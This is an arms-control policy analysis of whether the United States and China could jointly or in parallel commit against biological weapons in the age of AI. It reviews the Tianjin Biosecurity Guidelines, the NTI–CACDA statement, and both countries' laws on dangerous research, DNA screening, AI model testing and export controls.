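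Some evidence suggests that a norm against biological weapons exists. No government now admits to having them, and even hostile governments use the terms of the Biological Weapons Convention when they accuse one another. But governments that only wanted to appear to obey the norm, as the Soviet Union did, would behave the same way.

A US–China statement could reinforce the norm against biological weapons by showing that two rivals agree on it. By itself this would probably have a small effect, because both governments already say they oppose these weapons. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), looks at what else might influence a state's intentions, including transparency and the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out. According to NTI's summary, one group of contributors considers transparency necessary but not sufficient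 for reducing biological arms races.

A statement could also backfire by drawing attention to biological weapons. If two presidents announce that AI has made these weapons a serious danger, a general in a third country may conclude that the weapons are worth having. A short text that restates the ban without describing new capabilities would reduce this risk.

### The case against signing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit, argues that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. Its two historical warnings are Japan, which left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the BWC and cheated. In both cases, the institute argues, the agreement constrained the honest parties and gave the dishonest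 one an advantage.

In the worked example, this is the fear of scoring 0 while the other side scores 3 or 5. It is a good argument against a treaty limiting how powerful American AI models can be, because the United States would give up something useful without being able to tell whether China was doing the same. It is a weaker argument against a promise about biological weapons, because the BWC already forbids both countries to make them.

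The historical examples are also less clear than R Street suggests. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade. In the biological case, the United States had decided to give up its weapons for its own reasons before the treaty existed, so it was not tricked into disarming. The Soviet Union's secret arsenal could have been terrible in a war, but it is not known to have won Moscow any political concession. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, also argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations and that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

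R Street approves of "voluntary norms" that don't require the United States to hold back while a competitor continues. A joint statement that created no treaty obligation might qualify, although R Street would probably object if diplomats later tried to expand it into limits on AI models.

Lewis, writing in August 2026, doubts that the conditions for an agreement exist. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the Cold War grew out of a fear both sides shared after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders in both countries still remembered the Second World War. He sees no similar fear of AI in Beijing, where officials seem to believe they can manage the risk without slowing down. He also thinks agreement becomes harder with every additional participant, so he would not begin at the United Nations.

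Lewis is probably right that shared fear would help, but it is less necessary if he is also right that AI leaves biological weapons unattractive. Both governments would then be close to the third row of the table, where a government is better off refraining even if it does not trust its rival. They could sign without a shared crisis, each for its own reasons.

Besides fear, political changes such as a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between rivals possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which summarizes a book by Jane Vaynman. This explanation fits the 1992 statement with Russia better than it fits China today.

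Lewis's second warning is that China may negotiate to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China carefully proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, likewise argues that China benefits from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Seeking advantage through arms control is common and does not rule out a useful agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes advantage as one of three normal aims of arms control, along with disarmament and stability, and argues that governments have often pursued several at once. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that the United States also sought advantage, favoring limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

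A narrow promise offers little opportunity for this tactic because it would not affect chips or commercial models. The main opportunity would be a clause on military biological work abroad, which would mostly affect the United States.

### The case for signing

Paxton is more worried about what the two governments will come to believe if they say nothing. American politicians and company leaders are calling for the United States to keep its lead in AI and shut China out, and some people developing the technology say it could end humanity. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders might see this as a threat, whatever Washington says to reassure them. Paxton also draws on Jervis to argue that leaders usually assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. A Chinese official who thinks the United States wants to dominate through AI may more readily believe that it also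 wants biological weapons.

In the worked example, Paxton is concerned with *p*, the chance that the other side refrains. Suppose rivalry over AI lowers a government's estimate of *p* from 0.70 to 0.60. The government now arms because its estimate has fallen below 2/3, even though neither side has built anything and the weapons are no more useful than before. Something similar may have happened in the 1970s, when Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States still had a program and enlarged their own.

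In the same example, a bare signature would raise the estimate only from 0.60 to about 0.61, which is not enough. The promise described earlier, which a violator would be reluctant to make, would raise it to about 0.84. So if Paxton is right about the danger, the two governments would need to add a commitment of that kind to their signatures, such as agreeing to answer questions about particular laboratories.

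Paxton offers the change in Chinese beliefs as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened. Chinese officials were suspicious of American biological work long before the current competition over AI. But the argument does not depend on being certain of the change, because a statement would require little of either state and a secret arms race based on a mistake would be very dangerous.

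A promise might also work better than the calculation suggests, because the calculation covers only what can be inferred from a signature about an existing program. Charness's students cooperated more often partly because each could expect the other to take the promise seriously. If neither government has a program and each is still deciding whether to start one, a public promise could give each a reason to expect restraint from the other.

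### Would the promise bind the United States more tightly?

Skeptics of arms control often argue that democracies keep agreements that their opponents break. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) writes that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations and keeps following an agreement long after the other side has stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

In theory, an American promise should be harder to break than a Chinese one and easier to believe. Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, uses the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down. The political scientist Slantchev notes that democratic leaders are supposed to be better at showing their intentions because political opponents can openly challenge them.

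The history of biological weapons supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Reporters and a Senate committee exposed American lapses, while the Soviet program stayed largely hidden until scientists defected. But American openness did not convince Moscow that Nixon's renunciation was real. The claim that Washington keeps quiet about violations fits this history poorly. Every year from 1984, Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC, and it still publicly accuses Russia of doing so.

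The United States gave up biological weapons long ago, so a new statement would only add to existing restraints. Even an unequal promise would not create the serious problem of making the United States give up a useful weapon that China could keep. But American officials might interpret the statement more strictly than Chinese officials do and cancel some legitimate biodefense work to avoid criticism.

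### False reassurance

The more serious danger is that a government might believe a false promise and relax. Jervis wants leaders to understand one another's fears, but he also warns of this danger. British leaders in the 1930s thought that Hitler had limited grievances and that addressing them would satisfy him. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but it was disastrous because Germany was aggressive.

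In the worked example, the mistake would be to treat a bare signature as if signing had required a sacrifice, and so to be 87 percent confident when the evidence supports only 66 percent. An American government that made this mistake would probably be deciding how much to spend on vaccines, disease detection and intelligence about China, rather than whether to build biological weapons. A reassuring statement could give budget officials an excuse to cut all three kinds of spending.

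The two governments could sign and still keep those precautions. Good defenses would make the promise easier to keep, because a state that can survive its rival's cheating does not need to be as sure that the rival is complying. Defenses would also make the rival nervous if it could not tell them from weapons work, so each side would have a reason to explain more about its own defensive work.

Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into smaller ones, an idea he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Each side can then see whether the other has done its part before risking anything more. Washington and Beijing might begin by exchanging the names of a few institutes and answering one question each about published research. If either government failed to do even that, the other would have a useful warning and would have lost very little by trying.

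## What do earlier Chinese–American texts on biosecurity show?

Chinese and American experts have agreed on two texts about biosecurity, meaning measures against the misuse of biology. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 set out ten principles for scientists. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued a joint statement on keeping modern biology and AI out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. No government promises anything about its own weapons work in either text.

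The texts show that Chinese and American experts can agree even when their governments are quarreling. But the United States, which supported the Tianjin Guidelines at the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, now opposes a single sentence acknowledging them there.

### How a Chinese proposal became a joint text

In 2006 the BWC's members agreed that codes of conduct could make scientists more aware of the ban on biological weapons. Ten years later China and Pakistan proposed a model code drafted by scholars at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy. In *Building up the defense line*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Zhao (2022) reports that two Chinese ministries supported the drafting. In June 2018 about 100 diplomats and experts discussed the draft at a seminar in Tianjin.

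At the end of 2020, two other organizations offered to develop the proposal with the Tianjin center: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the US and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 scientific academies. The partners agreed to name the result after Tianjin. They revised the text with advice from about 20 experts at two online workshops in April and May 2021 and published it that July. They also worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

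The two governments were then blaming each other for COVID-19. Wang noted these tensions in the *South China Morning Post* when China presented the guidelines in Geneva. The dispute evidently did not prevent work on the guidelines, perhaps because scientists wrote them and the text did not concern the origin of the virus.

### The ten principles

The full text is an annex to China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), the paper in which the two governments asked the BWC to endorse it. In shortened form:

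| Principle | What scientists or their institutions should do |
|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use |
| Laws and norms | Know and obey the law, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct | Remember that research could help make weapons, and take steps to prevent misuse |
| Research participants | Protect the people and animals they study |
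| Research management | Consider security risks at every stage and set up oversight |
| Education and training | Teach staff at all levels about the rules, with regular ethics training |
| Publication | Weigh the benefits of publishing against the possible harm |
| Public engagement | Explain the science and argue for its peaceful use |
| Role of institutions | Keep expertise, equipment and buildings from serving harmful purposes |
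| International cooperation | Share good practice and help respond to biological threats |

The guidelines are not binding, but they encourage scientists, research institutions and governments to put elements of the text into their own rules. They define "scientists" broadly to include people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological work in the public or private sector. This definition covers a researcher at a military institute, although the guidelines don't mention armed forces or AI.

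The principles would do little to stop a state program. They direct scientists to obey the ban on biological weapons, but don't cover what to do if a superior orders work that violates it, or where to report such an order. They also depend on scientists knowing what their work is for, and most researchers in the Soviet program apparently did not.

### What happened at the 2022 review conference

China and Pakistan asked the BWC's Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines. They also wanted members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report the results to the next review conference, now due in 2027.

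The proposal had wide support. Many states had backed it at an expert meeting in 2021, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) urged governments to endorse the text, which it had helped to write. Tianjin University reported that representatives of Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favor at an event during the conference. The United States also supported the proposal, which put it on the same side as Russia only weeks after Russia had taken its charges about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council.

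On 15 December 2022, the day before the conference ended, the draft final document still encouraged governments to adopt elements of the guidelines. The version delegates approved did not mention the guidelines. China's ambassador, Li Song, said he regretted the omission, according to Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

The conference worked by consensus, so any government could block a passage. Russia refused to accept the customary review of the treaty's articles, and the delegates removed many other disputed passages to save the rest. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls this method "consensus by deletion". CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) lists the endorsement among several measures that had broad support but were dropped, along with every reference to gender.

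Neither CBW Events nor Mackby and Katakam name a government that objected to the guidelines. Someone may have disliked them, or negotiators may have given them up in exchange for something else. In either case, agreement between the United States, China and Russia was not enough to get them adopted.

### How American support turned into opposition

The guidelines came up again in the working group that the 2022 conference had set up to strengthen the treaty. The group's successive drafts referred to them in increasingly cautious terms.

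| Date | Document | Treatment of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Chinese–Pakistani proposal | "Endorse" them and encourage voluntary use |
| 15 December 2022 | Draft of the review conference's final document | Encourage governments to adopt elements of them |
| 16 December 2022 | Final document | No mention |
| October 2025 | Draft report of the working group | "Welcome" them as one of several useful models |
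| August 2026 | Revised draft report | "Acknowledge" their development |

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) stressed in its October 2025 wording that use of the guidelines was voluntary. But in December the American delegation would not accept a paragraph that endorsed the guidelines without mentioning any others. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) cites this as an example of how political change at home affects a country's position in Geneva.

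The August 2026 draft partly met the American objection. Its first sentence encouraged the use of guidelines and codes of conduct in general, and only the second acknowledged the Tianjin text. The American delegate accepted the first sentence but wanted to delete the second. Russia's delegate wanted to keep the sentence on Tianjin and delete the general one.

Other delegates looked for a compromise, according to the United Nations transcript. Iran suggested that members only "take note" of the guidelines, and Cuba proposed naming them as one example among others. Canada was happy with the draft as it stood. India did not oppose a reference but pointed out that three non-governmental institutions had written the text outside the BWC, with 20 participants, and that many countries had not been involved. This fairly corrected the Chinese ambassador's 2022 description of the guidelines as the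 work of scientists from more than 20 countries.

China's delegate said only one country objected to the sentence, and he asked why. He added that China had already given up "endorse" because some governments had concerns, and would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". The American delegate gave no reason before the chairman moved on.

The guidelines' name may be part of the problem. Zhao's article praises them as the first international biosecurity initiative named after a Chinese city and "featuring Chinese solutions". An American administration that sees China as its main rival may not want to help promote them, whatever they contain. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that the United States accepted the general sentence about codes of conduct. A joint statement would have a better chance of being accepted if neither government could present it as its own achievement.

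Negotiators may not have agreed on the sentence yet. CBW Events' reports on the rest of the August session mention no agreement on it. The working group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

### Do institutions use the guidelines?

Several organizations have recognized the guidelines, but this is weak evidence that laboratories have changed their practices. Mackby and Katakam write that more than 140 academies have adopted them. The InterAcademy Partnership itself reports only that one of its committees reviewed the text, its steering committee approved it, and the partnership encouraged its member academies to spread it. An academy can belong to the partnership without having changed any of its own rules.

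China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the World Health Organization has included the guidelines in its global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. Their inclusion probably matters more than the academies' support, because health ministries and universities may consult the framework when they write their own rules. The ministry also says China has circulated the guidelines as a document of the UN General Assembly, but this does not mean that other governments approve of them.

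Better evidence would be universities that had rewritten their codes, trained their staff or stopped a risky experiment as a result. In 2021 China and Pakistan proposed an exchange of experience that might have produced some of this evidence, but the review conference dropped the proposal along with the endorsement.

### The NTI–CACDA statement of February 2026

The more recent text came from a Track II dialogue, in which non-governmental experts from two countries meet, often with their governments' knowledge. NTI and CACDA held a first exchange in 2024 and a video meeting in January 2025. The experts discussed oversight of dual-use research, synthesis screening, safeguards for AI in biology and training for younger specialists, according to NTI (2025). They met in Beijing in November 2025, with participants from universities, companies and non-governmental organizations.

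The statement was a result of the Beijing meeting. The two chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, signed it. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) makes seven requests of "the international community":

- treat cooperation against misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority;
- take part in joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI;
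- invest in biosecurity, including technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology;
- pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of the customers who place them;
- support experts in developing standards for the oversight of dual-use research;
- develop national and international rules against the risks of mirror life;
- keep training new biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

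The statement does not mention state weapons programs or the BWC. It refers once to "malicious actors", which could include a government, but then describes the aim as preventing misuse by non-state actors. The organizers probably chose subjects both sides could agree on, rather than omitting state programs for lack of interest, since NTI has written elsewhere about what might lead a state to want biological weapons. State programs were also not among the main themes NTI listed for the January 2025 meeting.

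Two of the requests could still affect government laboratories. Standards for dual-use research might apply to military institutes as well as universities, although the statement leaves this open. The request on mirror life goes further because it reaffirms a shared view that such organisms "should never be created", with no exception for governments or defensive work.

Mirror life is easier to renounce than biological weapons in general. Nobody has made it, so neither country would have to close a program or explain an old one. The proposed rule also forbids a kind of organism whatever its purpose, so an investigator who found one would not need to know why somebody had made it, as they would under the BWC's general purpose criterion. If the two governments wanted to begin with a narrow promise about their own laboratories, mirror life might be a better subject than AI.

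### Two texts compared

| | Tianjin Guidelines | NTI–CACDA statement |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership | NTI and CACDA |
| Addressees | Scientists, research institutions and governments | The "international community" |
| Subject | Responsible conduct in biological research | Misuse by non-state actors, AI safeguards, screening and mirror life |
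| State programs | Covered only by the general duty to obey the ban on biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Official backing | China formally subscribes; the United States backed endorsement in 2022 but now opposes a reference at the BWC | Neither government signed it |

The NTI–CACDA statement is closer in subject to a promise about AI, but the guidelines came much closer to being government policy. China's diplomats promoted the guidelines for years, and American diplomats supported them for a time. The NTI–CACDA statement has no comparable record of diplomatic support. A Chinese arms control association would be unlikely to sign a text that its government strongly opposed, but the absence of an official objection doesn't commit a ministry to anything.

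### Why a promise about weapons is harder

Agreeing on the two texts did not require discussing the past. A scientist in Tianjin and one in Baltimore can both want safer laboratories, whatever they think about China's alleged past weapons program or the research at Fort Detrick. The two governments would find these subjects harder to avoid because each has published accusations against the other.

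The Tianjin Guidelines did not need inspections, because a university that ignores them breaks no promise and does not put a foreign country at a military disadvantage. A government that secretly broke a promise about weapons could put other countries at such a disadvantage.

The experts also had no authority over their countries' armed forces. They could agree more easily because they were recommending good practice to others and could leave the hard decisions to officials. The same words from a president would be a commitment, and defense ministries would want to check how every phrase might affect biodefense.

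Washington and Beijing might still be able to issue a statement by themselves, even though the guidelines failed in Geneva. At the BWC, any of 189 parties can object, while a bilateral text needs only two governments to agree. The American change of position is more worrying, because a joint statement would need US support. If an administration can turn against a voluntary code for scientists that its predecessor supported, a later president could also disown a joint statement on weapons.

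Still, the guidelines took only about six years to go from a university's draft to a text that both governments were ready to endorse. NTI and CACDA plan to continue their dialogue, and their experts could try out wording about state programs before any official has to defend it. They might start from the Tianjin definition of "scientists", which covers the public sector, and propose that both governments tell researchers in military laboratories that the ban on biological weapons applies to their work. This would not require either government to account for past conduct or use the disputed name.

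## Could each country's own rules support parallel commitments?

The United States and China could make parallel commitments instead of negotiating a common text. Each government would announce that it will use its own laws for the same purpose. Both countries ban biological weapons at home, restrict dangerous research and control exports of dual-use biological goods. They have done less about DNA orders and AI models, and many of their rules in these areas are new, partial or voluntary.

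Most of these rules apply to companies, universities and private individuals, so a government could enforce nearly all of them while running a secret weapons program. A promise about state programs would have to cover soldiers, intelligence officers and the people who give them orders.

### Criminal law

The United States carried out Article IV of the BWC, which requires a domestic ban, through Congress's *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*. The act was also meant to protect the country against terrorists, but not to restrict peaceful research. It added section 175 to the federal criminal code. Under that section, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), anyone who knowingly develops, makes, acquires or keeps a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or knowingly helps a foreign state or organization do so, can go to prison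 for life. The section also applies abroad when the offender or victim is American.

Section 175 also punishes attempts and conspiracies. This matters for AI because a court might decide that a design on a computer does not yet count as developing a weapon. Prosecutors could still bring conspiracy charges against scientists who had agreed to build one.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons. It also forbids encouraging, funding or helping others to obtain them. The Criminal Law has no separate biological weapons offense, so prosecutors would have to rely on broader crimes, such as illegally making, trading, transporting or storing infectious germs or poisons in a way that endangers the public, which carries sentences from three years in prison to death. These crimes apply more clearly to a stock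 of germs than to a computer file, although Chinese law also punishes preparation for a crime.

### Dangerous research

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025, led to two new policies in 2026. The order concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. Trump told officials to stop paying for such work in "countries of concern", giving China as the only example, and to suspend federal funding for it elsewhere until they had written a new policy. Institutions that receive federal research money must also certify that they do not take part in work abroad that breaks these rules.

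*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. If a project might produce a dangerous result, a new independent board must review it and advise the agency that would fund it. Scientists must declare in writing whether the policy covers their work, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations from scientists who say their work is not covered. Violators can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

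A laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. The administration acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop everyone from doing dangerous research. The system is also unfinished. Agencies had until mid-November to send institutions detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

China's Biosecurity Law covers biotechnology research regardless of who funds it, and classifies it as high, medium or low risk. Only organizations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must first get approval or register it. For forbidden research, officials can impose fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), or more if the work was very profitable, and can ban the people responsible from the field for life.

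The Chinese law therefore covers more laboratories, but the American policy is clearer about what they may not do. The policy lists seven kinds of dangerous result, while the Chinese law forbids research that endangers public health or damages the environment and leaves officials to decide which research does so. Scientists in China might have to ask officials whether a project is allowed, which American scientists could probably work out from the policy's text.

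### DNA orders

American rules on synthesis screening have been unstable. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and President Biden later made screening a condition of federal funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the Biden framework within 90 days.

The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify its customers, report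 suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

NTI points out that privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that do not screen, and that a later administration could change the policy again. Scientists who spoke to the journal *Science* also had reservations, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only inside the United States.

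Congress could extend screening to the whole American market, and bills in both chambers would do much of this. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking for such a law, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). NTI hopes for a single bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

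China does not appear to have a public rule that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders and customers, although some Chinese suppliers do so voluntarily. Officials could start from the Biosecurity Law, which requires buyers of certain listed equipment and biological materials to keep the purchases traceable and bars individuals from buying them. In their February 2026 statement, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association asked for mandatory screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". That wording suits parallel commitments because each government could write its own rule.

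Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards without any diplomacy, because they want to keep selling in the American market. This could work well for suppliers in Europe, where governments are considering their own rules, but it is less promising for China. The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, restricts federal spending on biotechnology companies that the United States considers a security threat, and its main targets are Chinese. A Chinese supplier that expects to be shut out regardless has little reason to seek American certification, so Beijing would probably have to require screening itself.

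### AI models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as Nextgov quotes it. The plan called for screening DNA orders and for government testing of the most advanced models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, does this testing with help from the national security agencies. Companies let the center examine their models by agreement, and no federal statute appears to require them to submit a model for biological testing before releasing it.

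Some US states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives someone expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

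China's binding rules for AI services are mainly about what the public sees. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical document, companies were to watch for the use of generative AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but most of the document's detailed requirements were about forbidden content, personal data and similar matters.

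The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, deals with the danger more directly. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Developers do not have to follow this advice, and no public Chinese rule from 2026 appears to require them to test models for biological risk.

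Neither country has told developers what level of biological capability would bar a model from release. The two governments could announce that they both take the problem seriously, but they do not yet have matching rules.

### Exports

Both governments require licenses to export certain germs, toxins, equipment and technical information. The US Commerce Department runs the American system under the Export Administration Regulations. In January 2025 it extended these controls to some advanced laboratory instruments, partly because it feared that other countries could use data from these instruments, together with AI, for military purposes. China's Ministry of Commerce runs a similar system under the 2020 Export Control Law and regulations on dual-use goods that took effect in December 2024. Those regulations replaced separate 2002 rules on biological exports.

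China does not belong to the Australia Group, in which the United States and its partners coordinate their export control lists, but China's list covers many of the same goods. A company in either country that knowingly sold equipment to a foreign biological weapons program would probably break its own government's rules.

| Function | American rule | Binding, and who enforces it | Chinese rule | Binding, and who enforces it |
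|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban | Section 175 of the criminal code | Yes; Justice Department | Biosecurity Law and Criminal Law | Yes; police and prosecutors |
| Risky research | July 2026 policy | Only where federal money is involved; funding agencies | Biosecurity Law | Yes, whoever pays; health, science and agriculture officials |
| Synthesis screening | NSTM-6 | For recipients of federal life science money, with full effect in October 2027; NIST and funding agencies | No general screening rule apparent; buyers must keep some purchases traceable | Tracing is binding; government departments |
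| Model testing | Federal testing by agreement; state laws on safety plans | Testing is voluntary; California's attorney general enforces that state's law | Framework 2.0; 2023 measures on generative AI | The framework is voluntary; the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies enforce the measures |
| Export control | Export Administration Regulations | Yes; Commerce Department | Export Control Law and 2024 regulations | Yes; Ministry of Commerce and customs |

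### What both governments could announce

The two countries' criminal bans on biological weapons are their most closely matched rules. Without passing a new law, each government could declare that its law already forbids anyone to develop biological weapons, that using AI is no defense, and that soldiers and officials are not exempt. The point about soldiers and officials would be the most useful because it is the only one that concerns the state itself, but lawyers in both countries would have to confirm it.

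The two countries' export control rules match almost as closely, but China objects to how the United States applies its own. Both governments could still announce that they will refuse to license any export they believe would help a biological weapons program. Each would decide for itself which buyers to suspect, so the United States could keep refusing sales to Chinese military institutes.

Parallel commitments on dangerous research would be difficult because the American policy treats China as part of the problem. It forbids federal funding for life science research in any country of concern, including China, however harmless the experiment. Chinese officials would be reluctant to praise such a policy as a shared achievement. American officials do have one reason to want a matching Chinese policy, since their own "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research. But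 Beijing would probably want to write its own definition of that research, and the two definitions might differ on the experiments that worry the other side.

Mirror life is a better place to start. In a footnote, the U.S. Government counts the creation of mirror organisms as a dangerous result, so American agencies may not pay for it. China's 2023 rules on research ethics require a second expert review before anyone creates new species that could have a major effect on human health or the environment. Mirror organisms would very likely qualify, although a review is weaker than a ban. If Beijing also refused to fund such work, the two governments could announce the same policy on the same day:

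> No public money will pay for the creation of mirror organisms, in civilian or military laboratories.

A funding ban has an advantage over most domestic rules because it restricts the government's own spending. Military laboratories run on public money, so the ban would apply to them without a special clause, though naming them would leave less room for argument.

Synthesis screening would require the most new work from China, and some from the United States. Before the May 2026 summit, Wormuth asked both presidents to promote mandatory screening, which neither country had in force as a national requirement. The United States has now set a date for its federally funded laboratories, and China could aim for the same one. The two governments might promise that by October 2027 every publicly funded research laboratory will buy only from suppliers that screen. China could use its own list of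 dangerous sequences and its own inspectors.

One advantage of such promises is that each side could see whether the other had issued the rules it promised, because laws and regulations are public. If Beijing promised a screening rule by October 2027 and published nothing, American officials would know without sending inspectors to China. Checking whether Chinese suppliers obeyed the rule would be harder, but still easier than finding a secret laboratory, because researchers could place test orders if both governments allowed it.

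Parallel commitments are also easy to drop. The American screening requirement has had two versions under two administrations in about three years, and both 2026 policies rest on an executive order that the next president could cancel. Congress could make them more durable by putting them into law. China's rules change less often, but the Communist Party's leaders can decide how strictly to enforce them, and foreigners may not notice a change in enforcement.

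### Do the rules reach the armed forces?

Section 175 applies to "whoever" develops a biological weapon and has no written exception for government employees. An Army scientist who knowingly worked on one would be committing a crime, even under orders. But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring the case. If the president had approved the program, the department would be unlikely to prosecute until someone else held the office, and the president could pardon those involved before leaving.

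Although the July 2026 research policy focuses on grants, its definition of a principal investigator includes researchers at federal laboratories, and its definition of a research institution includes government agencies. On a plain reading, it covers the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick. But its main penalty is the loss of federal money, which would have little effect on a laboratory that the government wanted to fund.

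Secrecy is another limit. The review board must report publicly every year on its recommendations, but it may leave out anything that could harm national security. Agency heads can also ask for a review within 30 days if a project is critical to national security and its benefits exceed its risks. The ban on dangerous research still applies, but the projects other countries would most like to know about could get the fastest review and the least publicity.

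One sentence near the end of China's Biosecurity Law covers the armed forces. Under it, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces, makes the rules for their biosecurity activities, following the law's principles. The ban on biological weapons is surely one of those principles, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly argue that it binds the military. But the commission does not appear to have published its rules, so outsiders cannot tell who approves research on toxins or what happens to an officer who breaks the ban. Military prosecutors and courts, which are part of the armed forces, would handle any case against a soldier.

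The AI rules mostly do not cover government activity. China's 2023 measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an army institute could train its own model without an assessment. California's law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A weapons program would be unlawful and so would not be excluded, but the exclusion means a developer need not consider whether biodefense work by its government customers might be dangerous.

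Synthesis screening has a different weakness. Suppliers verify customers to catch people who pretend to be scientists or who have no good reason to order a dangerous sequence. A military medical institute could pass this check because it has real scientists and an obvious protective purpose, and the supplier has no way to discover what the institute's superiors intend.

Outsiders have a better chance of learning whether an American agency is following its own rules than whether a Chinese one is. China's internal inspectors report to the same leadership that would have to approve a program, and they do not publish their findings. If the two countries made matching announcements, Beijing would therefore learn more about American conduct than Washington would learn about China's. American negotiators might ask China to make up for this by publishing more, such as its military's rules for work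 on dangerous germs.

### AI in biodefense work

At least one public US text covers AI in government work on biological agents. It is a framework for the use of AI by national security agencies, issued by the Biden administration in October 2024. The framework banned a few uses, including taking humans out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its separate list of "high-impact" uses included AI for designing, developing or testing sensitive biological materials that might unintentionally become weapons. Agencies could proceed with high-impact uses if they first assessed the risks, tested the system and arranged for human oversight. Senior officials could waive these requirements.

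This is far from a promise not to use AI for biological weapons. The framework dealt with accidents, presumably because deliberately developing such weapons was already illegal. It is also unclear how far the Trump administration still applies the framework. The July 2026 policy adds little, since it does not cover most computer-only research. The White House science office will lead a group of agencies that monitors AI in biology, but the group has no stated power to stop a project.

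Existing reviews at two American agencies could also support a parallel commitment. The Defense Department checks its programs for compliance with arms control treaties, and the Department of Homeland Security does the same for its biodefense work. Either department could add a question to its review of every project that uses AI to predict or design harmful traits. Officials would already have the lawyers and security clearances they need.

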